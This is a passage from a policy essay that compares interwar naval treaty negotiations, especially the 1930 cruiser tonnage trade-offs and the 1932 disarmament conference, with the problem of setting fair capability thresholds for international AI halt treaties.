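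Politicians then settled what the experts could not. In October 1929, according to The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (1929), the United States accepted that Britain's many trade routes justified a larger total tonnage of cruisers, and Britain accepted that the United States should have a few more of the largest ones. The magazine called this parity a fiction and thought that it didn't matter. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, which the National Library of New Zealand reproduces, set these limits:

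| Cruisers | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy (guns over 6.1 inches) | 180,000 tons | 146,800 tons | 108,400 tons |
| Light (guns up to 6.1 inches) | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |

The treaty also contains an exchange rate. Under another article, also on the National Library of New Zealand site, the United States could give up any of its last three heavy cruisers, at 10,000 tons each, for 15,166 tons of light ones. A heavy ton was therefore worth about 1.52 light tons. If r is the value of a heavy ton in light tons, the American fleet is worth 180,000r + 143,500 and the British one 146,800r + 192,200. The two are equal when

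r = (192,200 − 143,500) / (180,000 − 146,800) ≈ 1.47.

At the treaty's rate of 1.52, the fleets differ by only 0.4 percent. If the United States made all three swaps at the treaty's figure of 15,166, its total would be 338,998 tons, two tons less than Britain's. The negotiators evidently chose the rate to make the totals match, without needing to work out how many light cruisers could beat a heavy one.

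The trade worked because the two navies wanted different ships and did not seriously expect to fight each other. Japan got less than either in both classes, though it got equality in submarines. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* reports that Japan was unhappy with its second-class status, and it refused to sign the next treaty. An exchange rate for AI would also go out of date much faster. The cruiser limits could stand until the end of 1936 because ships took years to build, but a rate between, say, American training runs and Chinese open-weight releases might be wrong within months.

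Trades can also cover more than one type of weapon. In May 1932 Gibson concluded that talks on each weapon separately would never succeed, because each had too many opponents, and that the only hope was a general scheme "in which everybody gets something he wants by giving up something he wants". Some delegations had already linked weapons in this way. Washington would abolish bombers only if submarines were abolished too, and Italy would give up submarines only if battleships were abolished. President Hoover offered a broad plan in June, but the conference did not adopt it. A state that dislikes one part of a package can block the rest.

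### Rules that are harder to slant

Instead of trading, the parties could include several domains and stop any program that crosses the threshold in at least one. For programs A and B, this "either" rule cut the gap between the two halts to two months. The 1932 resolution worked the same way, which helped in the case of gas. *Chemical and Bacteriological Weapons* (Rutgers, 1932) reports that the gas experts disagreed about whether gas was specifically offensive, but all agreed that it threatened civilians, so they could condemn it without settling their disagreement.

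An "either" rule, under which any one test can trigger a halt, raises the chance of a false alarm. If five independent tests each had a 5 percent chance of flagging a harmless model, the chance that at least one would flag it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Each state would also propose tests in fields where its rival leads. That could produce a good, strict treaty if both sides feared AI more than they feared each other, but otherwise they would probably sign nothing.

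Rivals could build the tests jointly. The land experts of 1932 agreed unanimously that destroying very strong fortifications takes guns above 320 millimeters, and that fortifications of medium strength take about 250. They disagreed about the caliber at which smaller guns began to threaten national defense. One group said about 100 millimeters, another 155 and a third 220. Joint work can establish what a weapon does, but the level at which it becomes unacceptable is a political choice. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 succeeded partly because the 150-kiloton limit was already set and the scientists only had to measure against it. Joint work on AI tests has another problem, because a state that helps write a test learns how to train a model to pass or fail it.

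A purpose clause backed by lists, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, covers what the lists omit. The gas experts of 1932 wrote an early version. It covered every harmful substance used to injure an enemy, with no exception for milder gases, because armies would have trouble telling these from other gases. But the Soviet delegation objected that the text dealt mainly with use in war and left peacetime preparation alone. American officials privately wanted to keep that freedom, and Gibson feared that others would see this as bad faith. Governments may agree quickly on a purpose clause because it doesn't restrict them until a war starts. For AI, the counterpart would be a clause that forbade misusing a model but not building one.

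Scheduled revision can correct a cut-off that turns out to favor one side. The naval treaty of 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches but raised the limit to 16 if any signatory of the 1922 treaty refused to conform by April 1937, according to the text on the National Library of New Zealand site. Japan and Italy had not signed when the head of the American delegation described the treaty to the Senate (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936). The states outside the treaty in effect set its limits. The gun limit rose to 16 inches, and by 1938 the parties had also abandoned their 35,000-ton ceiling on battleships, with the U.S. State Department refusing any new ceiling below 45,000 tons.

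A halt treaty could instead lower its compute limit automatically, for example by dividing it by three each year to keep up with better algorithms. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the limit would be about 3.4 times too strict after three years (27 / 8). Whoever was harmed by the error would have to persuade the others to change the limit, so the choice of default would also favor somebody.

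Governments could also fix the details before anyone knows whom they favor. The 1932 conference did not achieve this by voting for a principle and leaving the details to experts, because every delegation already knew what was in its own arsenal. Keeping negotiators ignorant would require some chance, such as drawing test questions by lot, after signature, from a pool that both sides had filled. That would hide small advantages in individual questions but not a lasting lead in a whole field. If negotiators drew the software weight for programs A and B at random between 0 and 1, A would still run a month and a half longer than B on average, so B would bargain over the odds. The method should work best for abilities that no program is close to, because nobody can yet predict who will get there first.

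A collective halt makes the crossing order matter much less, though the parties would still disagree about the date and scope of the freeze. Under an individual halt, each side has a reason to accuse the other, sometimes falsely, but under a collective halt, a state that reports its rival's crossing also stops its own laboratories, so both might prefer to say nothing. The treaty would therefore need inspectors who can declare a crossing without waiting for a complaint.

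### Is a slanted threshold worth having?

Since every remedy can fail, governments may have to choose between a slanted threshold and none. The argument for accepting the slant is that a treaty that stops one program early and the other a few months later still stops both. The 1930 treaty gives this some support, since it capped the cruisers of the three largest navies for six years even though Japan resented its share and the British-American rate was an accounting device.

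Critics can reply that a partial limit redirects competition. The 1922 treaty limited a cruiser's size and guns but not the number of cruisers, and Time noted during the 1927 talks that the result was a new type of "super-cruiser". The navies treated the maximum as a design target. An AI limit on the size of training runs could similarly push developers toward many runs just below it. Still, without the 1922 treaty the navies might have built even larger cruisers, and more of them. The fair comparison is with what states would do without a treaty, which is harder to know than what they did under one.

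The more serious objection is that a slanted definition leaves the proposer's own dangerous systems uncovered. In 1932, for example, the United States insisted that aircraft carriers were outside all three criteria, while the Japanese delegation called them "most suitable for making surprise attacks". Nine years later Japan used six of them to attack Pearl Harbor. Washington's position had protected Japan's carriers as well as its own. A ban might well have failed anyway, since Japan abandoned naval limits altogether within a few years, and the United States later needed its carriers to win the war. But an exemption in a treaty applies to every party, so a state that asks for one because it is ahead should expect to face the same systems in its rival's hands. An American exemption for models that laboratories use only internally would also cover Chinese laboratories.

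A slanted definition can also drive a rival out of the talks. The United States, Britain, France and Japan supported the conference's modest final resolution of July 1932, while Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union rejected it, according to a report on Papers Past. Germany declared that it could not continue without equal rights, a newspaper on the National Library of New Zealand site reported. The other powers conceded equality in principle that December, and Germany returned, but Hitler withdrew in October 1933. He probably would have done so under any definition, but the unequal rules gave him a complaint that many people outside Germany thought was fair.

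Whether the slant is tolerable therefore depends partly on how large it is compared with the delay needed to remove it. Suppose a draft favors one side by two months and a neutral text would take another year to negotiate. Both programs would train for twelve more months to spare one of them a two-month disadvantage. If the danger is real, the disadvantaged state should sign. If that state expects the gap to decide which side dominates, it will probably refuse, and calling the threshold a safety measure won't persuade it. The favored state's offer would be more credible if it gave up something first, such as its own exemption.
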